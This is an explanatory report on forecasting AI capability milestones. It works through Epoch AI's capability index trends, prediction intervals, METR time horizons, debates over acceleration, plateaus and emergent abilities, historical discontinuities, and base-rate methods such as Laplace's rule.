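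The measurements are imprecise even below 16 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range equal to about nine months of progress at the same rate.

The two scales can serve as a rough check on each other. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, using 60% of the models that had both measures. They report a strong relationship, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). Epoch AI observed that five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. By that rule, the ECI trend since September 2024, 14.2 points a year, implies a doubling every 129 days. METR's own figure is 89 days since 2024, the closer match in period, and 131 days since 2023. The rule is therefore too rough for converting a date on one scale into a date on the other.

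### When the line reaches 190

Epoch AI's table has enough data for a first forecast of the running example. The September trend rises from 137.30 on 12 September 2024 to 169.95 on 1 January 2027, a gain of 32.65 points in 841 days, or 14.2 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 20.05 points take another 516 days, and the line reaches 190 on 31 May 2028.

The line could pass 190 slightly before or after a model does. The 13 record-setting models used to fit the line were released 53 days apart on average, so the next record could come several weeks after the line passes 190. But a model that scores one point above the line reaches that score 26 days before the line does. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty in the line.

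For that uncertainty, Epoch AI publishes a 90% *prediction interval*, the range in which the next record-setting model should fall with a probability of 90% if it comes out on a given date. Epoch AI builds it from 500 bootstrap samples, alternative versions of the index that reflect the uncertainty in the scores. It fits a line to the record-setters in each version, and allows for the scatter of models around that line. The probability that a record-setter released at time t scores y or less is the average of 500 terms:

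P(score ≤ y) = (1/500) × Σ F((y − c − m·t) / s).

Each version has its own starting level c, slope m and typical miss s. F is Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes large misses more likely. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the result.

On 1 January 2027 the interval runs from 166.2 to 176.4 and extends further above the line than below it. The scatter in the formula is symmetrical, so the imbalance must come from the 500 versions of the index.

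This interval gives a range of scores for a given date. To get a range of dates for a score of 190, we extend each edge until it reaches 190. The upper edge was rising by about 16.9 points a year in the last quarter of 2026 and reaches 190 in October 2027. The lower edge was rising by about 12.8 points a year and reaches 190 in November 2028. A record-setter released in October 2027 would then have about a 5% chance of scoring at least 190, and one released in November 2028 about a 95% chance.

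| Edge or line | 1 January 2027 | Reaches 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper edge | 176.4 | October 2027 |
| Central line | 169.95 | end of May 2028 |
| Lower edge | 166.2 | November 2028 |

These dates are approximate. Epoch AI's table stops on 1 January 2027, and up to that date the edges of the range bend gradually away from the line. If they keep bending, the true range is wider than the one given here.

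### How the forecast fared

The fit includes no model released after 9 June 2026, so later models provide a fair test of it. The first was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released between early September and early November. The trend line rose from 165.2 to 167.9 over that period, and Lee gave the model's ECI as 166, within that range.

The trend line did less well in the second test. It predicted a score of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three days earlier, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 174. The upper edge of the interval was about 173.9 on the day of release. Because the published score is rounded to a whole number, it is unclear whether the model fell inside the interval or just above it.

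Fable 5.2's score of 174 was about six points above the line, which would not have reached 174 until the middle of April 2027, about five months later. Among the 13 models in the fit, the largest miss was 2.2 points, by GPT-5 Pro. If we treat the 13 scores as exact, the textbook formula for a prediction interval gives a range of only about 165.5 to 170.5 for 12 November. Fable 5.2 was near Epoch AI's interval only because that interval also allows for errors in the index.

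However, the index changed between the forecast and the test. Epoch AI switched it to a new statistical method on 4 November (*Our latest work*), five days before Fable 5.2 came out. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI reports that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

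Individual scores can shift by more than the average. By 11 November, Epoch AI had scored GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above Lee's figure. The new method may have moved Astra more than most models, or new test results may have raised its score. If the same shift affected Fable 5.2, it would have scored about 171 on the September scale. That is well inside the interval, but still further from the line than any of the 13 models in the fit.

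Epoch AI's new method cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. This choice affects the strongest models most. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken by itself implies an ability 33 points above the test's difficulty. Replacing perfect scores with 99% instead would reduce that gap to 22 points. The full fit draws on many tests, which dampens the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index still depends on this choice.

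A fair comparison requires refitting the 13 older scores with the new method, so that the line and the new model are on the same scale. Epoch AI describes Fable 5.2 as above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra, but cautions that it is a single data point. Hong lists GPT-6.2 Astra beside it at the top of the index, so a second model has passed 169. That makes a lucky result for one model a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shift in the scale. The later revision of the forecast is the place to decide whether the date for 190 should move.

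### What the interval leaves out

Epoch AI's forecasters calculated their interval by assuming that the same straight line will continue. The line's close fit to the 13 models, with an R² of about 0.98, does not guarantee that it will. Each record must be higher than the last, so almost any such series fits a rising line well. The line must also run for another 722 days to reach 190, which is longer than the 635 days the 13 models span.

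With so few models, the slope is uncertain, and the formula for the interval only partly accounts for this. It varies the scores but has no separate term for the chance that a different set of releases would have produced a different line. The textbook formula includes this term, which grows with distance from the data. If we treat the 13 scores as exact, scatter alone gives a margin of about 2.1 points either side of the line. Adding the term widens the margin to 2.5 points in November 2026 and 3.8 at the end of May 2028.

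An interval built around one curve shape also leaves out uncertainty about the shape itself. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's data and reports that four different shapes fit equally well but give different dates for distant milestones.

Measuring a score of 190 may require tests that don't exist yet. At 190 the formula predicts 97% on WeirdML and more than 99.9% on ARC-AGI, so neither would help much in measuring how far above 180 a model was. Epoch AI will need harder tests, whose difficulty is hard to estimate while most models fail them. Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The first model to do well on such a benchmark would get too high a score, which would fall as more results arrived.

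The most serious omission is a change of slope. The table shows when the line would reach 190 if its slope had changed on 9 June 2026, when the line was at 161.95.

| ECI points a year after 9 June 2026 | Reaches 190 |
|---|---|
| 6.4, the trend for non-reasoning models | October 2030 |
| 10 | March 2029 |
| 14.2, the September trend | end of May 2028 |
| 20 | November 2027 |
| 28.4, double the September trend | June 2027 |

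A slowdown of about 18% is enough to push the date past November 2028, the end of the interval, but progress would have to speed up by about 44% to move the date before October 2027.

The index has already had one such change. Epoch AI also fitted a line to the non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025. For mid-December 2024, the line's 90% interval runs from about 129 to 139. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.7. That is more than three points above the interval, even though Epoch AI fitted the line with hindsight, using models that came out after o1.

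Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their own scale. Using only data up to September 2024, they extrapolated the trend and compared the forecast with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because developers adopted reasoning so quickly. They had deliberately picked the worst moment, just as the first reasoning models appeared, so the test was harsher than it would be in an average year. But a forecaster at the time could not have known from the trend that this was the worst moment.

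Ho and colleagues point out that slower growth in computing power could slow progress in AI capabilities, while AI systems that contribute to AI research could speed it up. A forecaster who takes either possibility seriously can calculate the date under several slopes, as in the table, and give each slope a probability. Those probabilities have to come from evidence about computing power, research and past changes of pace, because the 13 scores contain almost no information about how likely each slope is.

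## Telling a plateau or a jump from a fault in the measure

A flat stretch or a sudden jump can come from how someone measures progress as well as from the models, so a forecaster should check the measure before changing the slope of the trend. In the summer of 2026, twelve weeks passed without a new ECI record. A forecaster who read this as a slowdown to 10 points a year would have made the forecast date for a score of 190 about ten months later, but in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the old trend line.

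### What makes a frontier go flat

Some tests are too hard to show progress. The sign is that all models score near zero, or near chance, while easier tests still separate them. In Epoch AI's official run on the Erdős problems, four of the five models settled none, so the run can't show which of those four is best or whether any improved on its predecessor. Giving partial credit or using an easier set of similar problems could reveal these differences.

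A test at its ceiling hides progress in the same way. Epoch AI had this problem when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-3, because most tests on which GPT-3 had earned a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 93% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On those two tests, progress would have appeared to stop. On METR's time horizon, which was not saturated, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36 and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a factor of 25. The second factor is smaller, but GPT-5 also came after a shorter wait, and the horizon doubled at a similar rate, about every 197 days in the first case and every 189 days in the second.

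METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement, though METR thinks its tasks could still reveal a much more capable model. A chart that recorded every later model as "over 16 hours" would show a plateau even if the models kept improving. A test's ceiling is the likely cause of a plateau when the best models score close together just below the highest attainable score but still differ on harder tests.

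The frontier also stays flat when nobody releases a stronger model. The 13 models in Epoch AI's September trend each set a record, at intervals of 16 to 104 days, so the 84 days without a new record by 1 September were long but not unprecedented. Developers trailing the leader were still improving. DeepSeek's V4 Pro rose from 149.2 in April to 155.2 in August, and Moonshot's Kimi models rose from 150.5 to 157.3 in five weeks. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra, although outsiders usually learn of such models only later.

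Testers can also cause gaps by not publishing results for some models. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

In a real slowdown, several developers release new flagship models that beat their predecessors by less than usual, and the shortfall appears on several tests that are neither too hard nor nearly solved. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a clear case from architecture. The Egyptians raised the record height of a building to 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, or anything more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. Height in metres has no upper limit, so the measure can't have caused that plateau.

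### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump out of smooth progress

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability

p^20.

The table shows what happens as p improves. The last column gives the average number of steps the model completes before its first mistake, counting a run with no mistakes as 20.

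| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of completing the task | Average steps before a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 82% | 18.0 |

Halving the error rate per step from 20% to 10% raises the chance of completing the task by 11 percentage points, and halving it again adds another 24. A forecaster who sees only completed tasks will therefore see little progress at first and then a steep climb. Also tracking how far the model gets on each attempt reveals progress from the start, because a model with a 1% chance of finishing already completes a fifth of the steps on average.

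The same arithmetic can make progress look as if it is running out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how long a task can be if the model is to complete it with a given probability s. Under the assumptions above, the answer is

number of steps = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. This improvement looks like a plateau on a test of single steps, where the score rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but it is a tenfold increase on a test of task length.

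The formula assumes constant accuracy, but Sinha and colleagues find that a model's accuracy does not stay constant through a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes. Falling accuracy makes long tasks harder than the formula implies, while self-correction makes them easier. The formula explains how a jump can arise, but it is too crude for forecasters to predict a date from one measurement of p. They would do better to measure success on tasks of several lengths.

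### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For instance, when a model has to work from a few examples in its instructions, its score stays at the level of random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among the cases. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, points out that if such jumps are real, extrapolating from smaller models would give forecasters little warning of what a larger one can do.

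Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, which requires every part to be right, as in the 20-step problem. When the researchers used smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct word or fragment of a word, they found steady and predictable improvement.

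Du and colleagues then found a jump that remained even on continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes how they compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. Abilities appeared once the loss fell below a threshold. Du and colleagues proposed to define an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. Lu and colleagues objected on other grounds, arguing that the supposedly new abilities come from a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This explanation of where an ability comes from could be true whether the ability arrives suddenly or gradually.

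Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. That is partly a question of definition, so experiments alone cannot answer it. The arithmetic of p^20 shows that steady improvement can produce a jump. It is still unclear whether all jumps arise this way, and the result from Du and colleagues is the best reason to doubt that they do.

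A forecaster can act without knowing who is right. Some milestones are all-or-nothing however anyone scores the parts, because a mathematical proof with one false step is invalid and a client won't pay for most of a working program. The forecaster needs to know whether a finer measure rises before the milestone is reached. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a particular task, partial scores will rise early enough to give a warning. If Du and colleagues are right, the forecaster needs to know the pre-training loss, which companies seldom publish for their best models.

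### The flat year of 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with an ECI of 126.2. No public model beat it for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. On 9 April 2024, almost thirteen months after GPT-4's release, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo raised the frontier to 127.6, 1.4 points above GPT-4. From September 2024 the frontier rose by about 14 points a year.

Extending the flat stretch would have produced a forecast more than 15 years too late. At 1.3 points a year, the frontier would have reached 150 in early 2041, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, sixteen months after that version of GPT-4 Turbo. Starting a year earlier gives a better forecast. An older version of Epoch AI's index includes GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6 in March 2022. A line from there to GPT-4 Turbo rises by 4.2 points a year and reaches 150 in autumn 2029, which is still about four years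 too late.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Epoch AI did not publish the index until 2025. A forecaster in April 2024 had to work from individual tests and release dates. Still, the later scores show how much they could have learned from those tests and dates.

The scores were too imprecise to establish a plateau. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the change between the models lies between a fall of 4 points and a rise of 7. A rise of 7 points would have matched the average pace of non-reasoning models from 2023 to early 2025. The June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 121.9, which is 4.3 points below the original, and that difference is larger than the entire gain of the flat year. In the older version of the index, the interval for the original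 GPT-4 was 18 points wide, twice as wide as it is now. Someone with only the tests of 2024 would probably have been even less certain.

GPT-4 was also an unusually strong starting point. The trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to non-reasoning models stood at about 123.0 when GPT-4 came out and did not reach GPT-4's score of 126.2 until September 2023. GPT-4's early lead over the trend may therefore account for about half the flat year. Rivals took almost a year to match GPT-4, and OpenAI did not replace it with a much stronger model in that time. But the early lead doesn't explain the whole flat year, because GPT-4 Turbo was more than two points below the line by April 2024.

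Progress was fast below the frontier. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 109.7 in February 2023, and its Llama 3-70B, a model of nearly the same size, scored almost 13 points higher, at 122.6, in April 2024. Developers were still finding ways to get much more out of a model of a given size, so the whole field probably hadn't run out of ideas. The gain doesn't prove that the frontier was about to move, because catching up is easier than leading.

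A forecaster in April 2024 therefore had good reasons not to extend the flat line, but much less reason to expect a slope of 14 points a year. OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model, and nothing in the public scores pointed to one. The sensible forecast would have extended the longer trend, with an interval wide enough to include both faster and slower slopes. Even that forecast would probably have been years too late for an ECI of 150.

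### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

By 2026 there was enough data to ask whether progress had really sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tests this on four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on version 1.1 of the test;
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath;
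- an index built from WeirdML V2, a version of the test of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | How progress changes |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | constant pace |
| Two lines | separate a and b for reasoning models and others | a jump and a new pace |
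| Line with at most one bend | bt, with b changing once if the data justify it | constant, or one change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | speeds up, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

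A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date and measured how far the curve's predictions missed the scores of later models. Then it added one more model and repeated both steps. The forecasts start in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated errors over several periods, but chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

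It also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by holding the frontier flat between releases or by drawing a line from one record to the next. Drawing a line addresses the problem that more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when capability rises at the same pace. The main conclusions held for all four versions.

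Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Across the three, using separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In the later September data, the two ECI lines are 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which is nearly nine months of progress at the old pace.

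Several of the curves that keep speeding up did almost as well as the overall winner on individual measures. To test the ranking, Epoch AI repeatedly removed one model, or a tenth of the days, and ranked the curves again. A curve joined the group of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repetitions. Enough curves qualified that Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

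The winning pair of lines relies on hindsight. Drawing a separate line for reasoning models requires knowing that they are a useful category, and in June 2024 nobody outside the laboratories could have known this. The test is good evidence that a *trend break* (a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes) happened, but not that anyone could have predicted it from the scores.

#### Did reasoning cause the break?

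Epoch AI warns that developers made several changes within a few months. They let models use more computation while answering, had them write out their reasoning, and trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The scores can't separate the effects of these changes.

The frontier for non-reasoning models rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. That is 11.3 points a year, much closer to the later pace of reasoning models than to the pace of the flat year before it. The single line of 6.4 points a year therefore averages a slow period and a fast one. Starting the count at the end of the flat year exaggerates the contrast, but the rise is large compared with the uncertainty in either score.

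An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fits this pattern. Epoch found that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The April date may partly result from the method. Epoch fitted a line with a bend, which can't represent a jump, so a sudden rise in September may have shifted the estimated bend to an earlier month. Even so, reasoning models may explain only part of the faster pace.

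#### Why WeirdML did not speed up

On WeirdML a single straight line forecast best, with no sign of acceleration. A floor or a ceiling is an unlikely explanation, because Epoch AI corrected for both. It converted each raw score using

corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score),

and set negative results to zero. If guessing earns 20% and the best possible score is 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes 50%.

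Epoch AI suggests that the rules of the test may be responsible. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Alternatively, progress on WeirdML may have sped up but the data are too thin to show it, since they include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared.

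The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. WeirdML is therefore a reason not to apply the faster pace to every kind of task. It also weakens forecasts that convert the ECI into a score on one benchmark. If the ECI has started rising faster and WeirdML scores have not, the relation between them may have changed, and a forecast that WeirdML scores will reach 90% by March 2027 could be too early.

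#### Whether METR's scale distorts the result

Acceleration on METR's measure could be a fault of the scale. METR assumes that the difficulty of a task for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

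Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon is in the flat region, so some of its successors' apparent progress may be due to the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The ECI and the mathematics index don't use human working times, and they sped up too, so this fault alone can't explain the acceleration.

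Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans seems to matter less for the pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and estimated times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all tasks alike moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. At one doubling every 131 days, an error that large moves the date of a milestone by about five months. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

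### The case for an approaching plateau

Rapid progress since 2024 could also be the steep part of an S-curve that is about to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes this case using METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. A single S-curve fitted to these horizons stops getting steeper and begins to level off on 6 June 2025, its *inflection point*.

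Their main argument uses two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Both "base" and "reasoning" follow an S-curve over time, and the two γ's set how much each contributes. Because the model multiplies the two, rapid growth in reasoning can keep the total growing almost exponentially as the base flattens. The fitted base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. From about 3 July 2026, the forecast separates from METR's exponential and starts to level off, which only another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would prevent.

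The argument is plausible as a general account of technology, and it explains why an exponential trend can show no sign of slowing until shortly before it ends. The statistical evidence for it is weak. On Ge and colleagues' measure, the single S-curve has an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to minimise that error, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number, and all the errors are measured on the same AI models used for the fit. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and present the plateau as a plausible alternative.

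METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. METR had fitted an S-curve itself and found an inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues prove a simplified result that offers another check. When several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, the exponential growth rate falls by an equal amount each time a curve passes its inflection point, reaching zero after the last. Doubling times should therefore get longer well before the plateau, but METR's had become shorter. The fitted model can produce a temporary speed-up because reasoning contributes almost nothing at first. The date of the plateau then depends on guessing the top of a curve from its lower half.

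#### What later models showed

The single S-curve soon stopped fitting the data. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is below about 4.6 hours. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on METR's newer test, which would raise the ceiling to roughly 7 hours. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours. METR can't measure that model precisely, but its estimate would have to be more than twice the true value for the model to fall under the ceiling.

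The two-curve forecast did better over the summer. Its reasoning curve was due to begin flattening on 6 June 2026, and Fable 5 set the summer's last ECI record three days later. On 1 September the prediction looked right. Then GPT-6 Astra raised the frontier, and Claude Fable 5.2 landed above the old trend even after adjusting for Epoch AI's change of method. Under the forecast, growth should have been fading by then. The ECI and the time horizon are different measures, but they had risen together until that point.

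In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models' abilities in AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added far longer tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show low ability at one date. METR could call this a plateau only if it repeated the tasks with later models and found little improvement.

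Later data have therefore contradicted the dates that Ge and colleagues estimated, at least for tasks with checkable answers. Their broader claim, that growth will end if breakthroughs stop, is much harder to test because a supporter can always attribute another year of growth to a new breakthrough. The claim would become a useful forecast if someone defined beforehand what counts as a breakthrough.

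### How often technologies jump

History gives a rough idea of how often to expect a jump far larger than anything in the recent trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials become superconducting. It measures a jump by the number of years of normal progress that arrived early:

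size of jump = gain / previous yearly rate − years since the last record.

If a technology normally gains 2 units a year and then gains 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it lies clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the old trend.

Ten events, including the atomic bomb, produced large, robust jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The two AI trends in the study were much smoother. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs never made a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short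 earlier trend.

The study gives several base rates that lead to very different forecasts. A trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The first rate implies a 0.1% chance of a large jump in the ECI frontier each year. The second implies about 9%, because the frontier has recently had about seven new records a year. Both rates are probably too high, because AI Impacts chose trends that it expected to contain jumps. Neither transfers well to AI benchmarks, where the whole record is only a few years long.

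An even bigger obstacle is that the jumps are too small. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the ECI frontier by 6.6 points in September 2024. By the formula above, that was a jump of about 0.8 years using the non-reasoning trend of 6.4 points a year, or about two years using the slower pace since GPT-4 that a forecaster would have seen at the time. This was the most important break in the ECI's history, yet both figures are far below the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. A ten-year jump today would add 142 points.

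The index's own history is a better guide to whether one release could take the frontier from 174 to 190. Public models set 17 new records between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and the largest gain was o1-mini's 6.6 points. A 16-point jump would be more than twice that. Seventeen records are too few to rule out such a jump, but they make it a poor central forecast.

The historical cases are more useful for understanding what causes jumps. Some of the largest came from a threshold, much like the jumps in all-or-nothing scores. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but those gains didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole distance. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental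 missiles. Forecasters could have foreseen that jump from the speed and range of rockets, but not from earlier ocean-crossing records.

Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. After one ceramic superconductor broke the temperature record in 1987, progress went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. The ECI followed the same pattern in 2024, when a sudden gain came with a slope more than twice as steep. A forecaster who sees a model land well above the trend should therefore consider both a single step up and faster progress from then on. The difference between the two projections will grow every month until the milestone.

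## Estimating dates for milestones that have no trend line

Mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, as Yates recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), and every attempt before November 2026 failed. On 1 January 2026, a forecaster had no series of scores to extend but could still estimate the probability of a proof that year from the run of failures.

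### A constant chance per year

The *hazard rate*, λ, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. To find the chance of success within a longer period t, cut the period into k short pieces. The chance of failing in one piece is 1 − λt/k, so the chance of failing in all of them is (1 − λt/k)^k. This approaches e^(−λt) as the pieces get shorter, and the chance of success within the period is therefore

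1 − e^(−λt).

At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of success is 9.5% over ten years and 63% over a century. If the hazard changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces λt. Hazards of 2%, 4% and 8% in three successive years add up to 14%, which gives a 13% chance of success, compared with 6% if the hazard had stayed at 2%.

Past mathematical conjectures offer one estimate of λ. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. Leaving out the open conjectures would make the typical wait look too short, so AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts every conjecture for as long as it stayed open. If 40 conjectures were still open after 50 years and one was then resolved, the estimated share still open would fall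 by a fortieth of its previous value.

The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. That corresponds to a constant hazard of ln 2 / 117, or 0.59% a year, whatever the conjecture's age. The Riemann hypothesis would then have had a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026 and a 5.8% chance within ten years. Bergal warns that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the estimated hazard too high. Especially hard conjectures may also become better known, which would make the estimate too low.

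Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems gives a very different rate. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of its problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Those 111 and the 652 still open in August 2026 add up to about 760, which implies a hazard of roughly 9% a year. The figure is rough because Bloom kept adding problems, and some of the 111 had old solutions that someone had only just rediscovered or verified. Many Erdős problems were also obscure, so their rate is a poor guide to when the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved.

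### Laplace's rule of succession

Often there is no list of similar events. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases, and illustrated it with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that beforehand every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

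(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds by adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, to the real ones. After n trials with no successes, that chance is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m trials gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success is m/(n + m + 1).

For events that can happen at any moment, the answer depends on how long a "trial" is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is one third. If a trial is a year, it is 10/21, or 48%. The two calculations start from different assumptions, since the yearly version implies a 91% chance of an earthquake in the first decade, before anyone has looked at a seismograph.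 Sevilla and Erdil recommend the value that the rule approaches as the trials become ever shorter. After n units of time without a success, the chance of one in the next m units is

m / (n + m).

The same formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait. If we have waited ten years so far, there is a 50% chance that we are in the second half of the wait, in which case it will end within another ten years.

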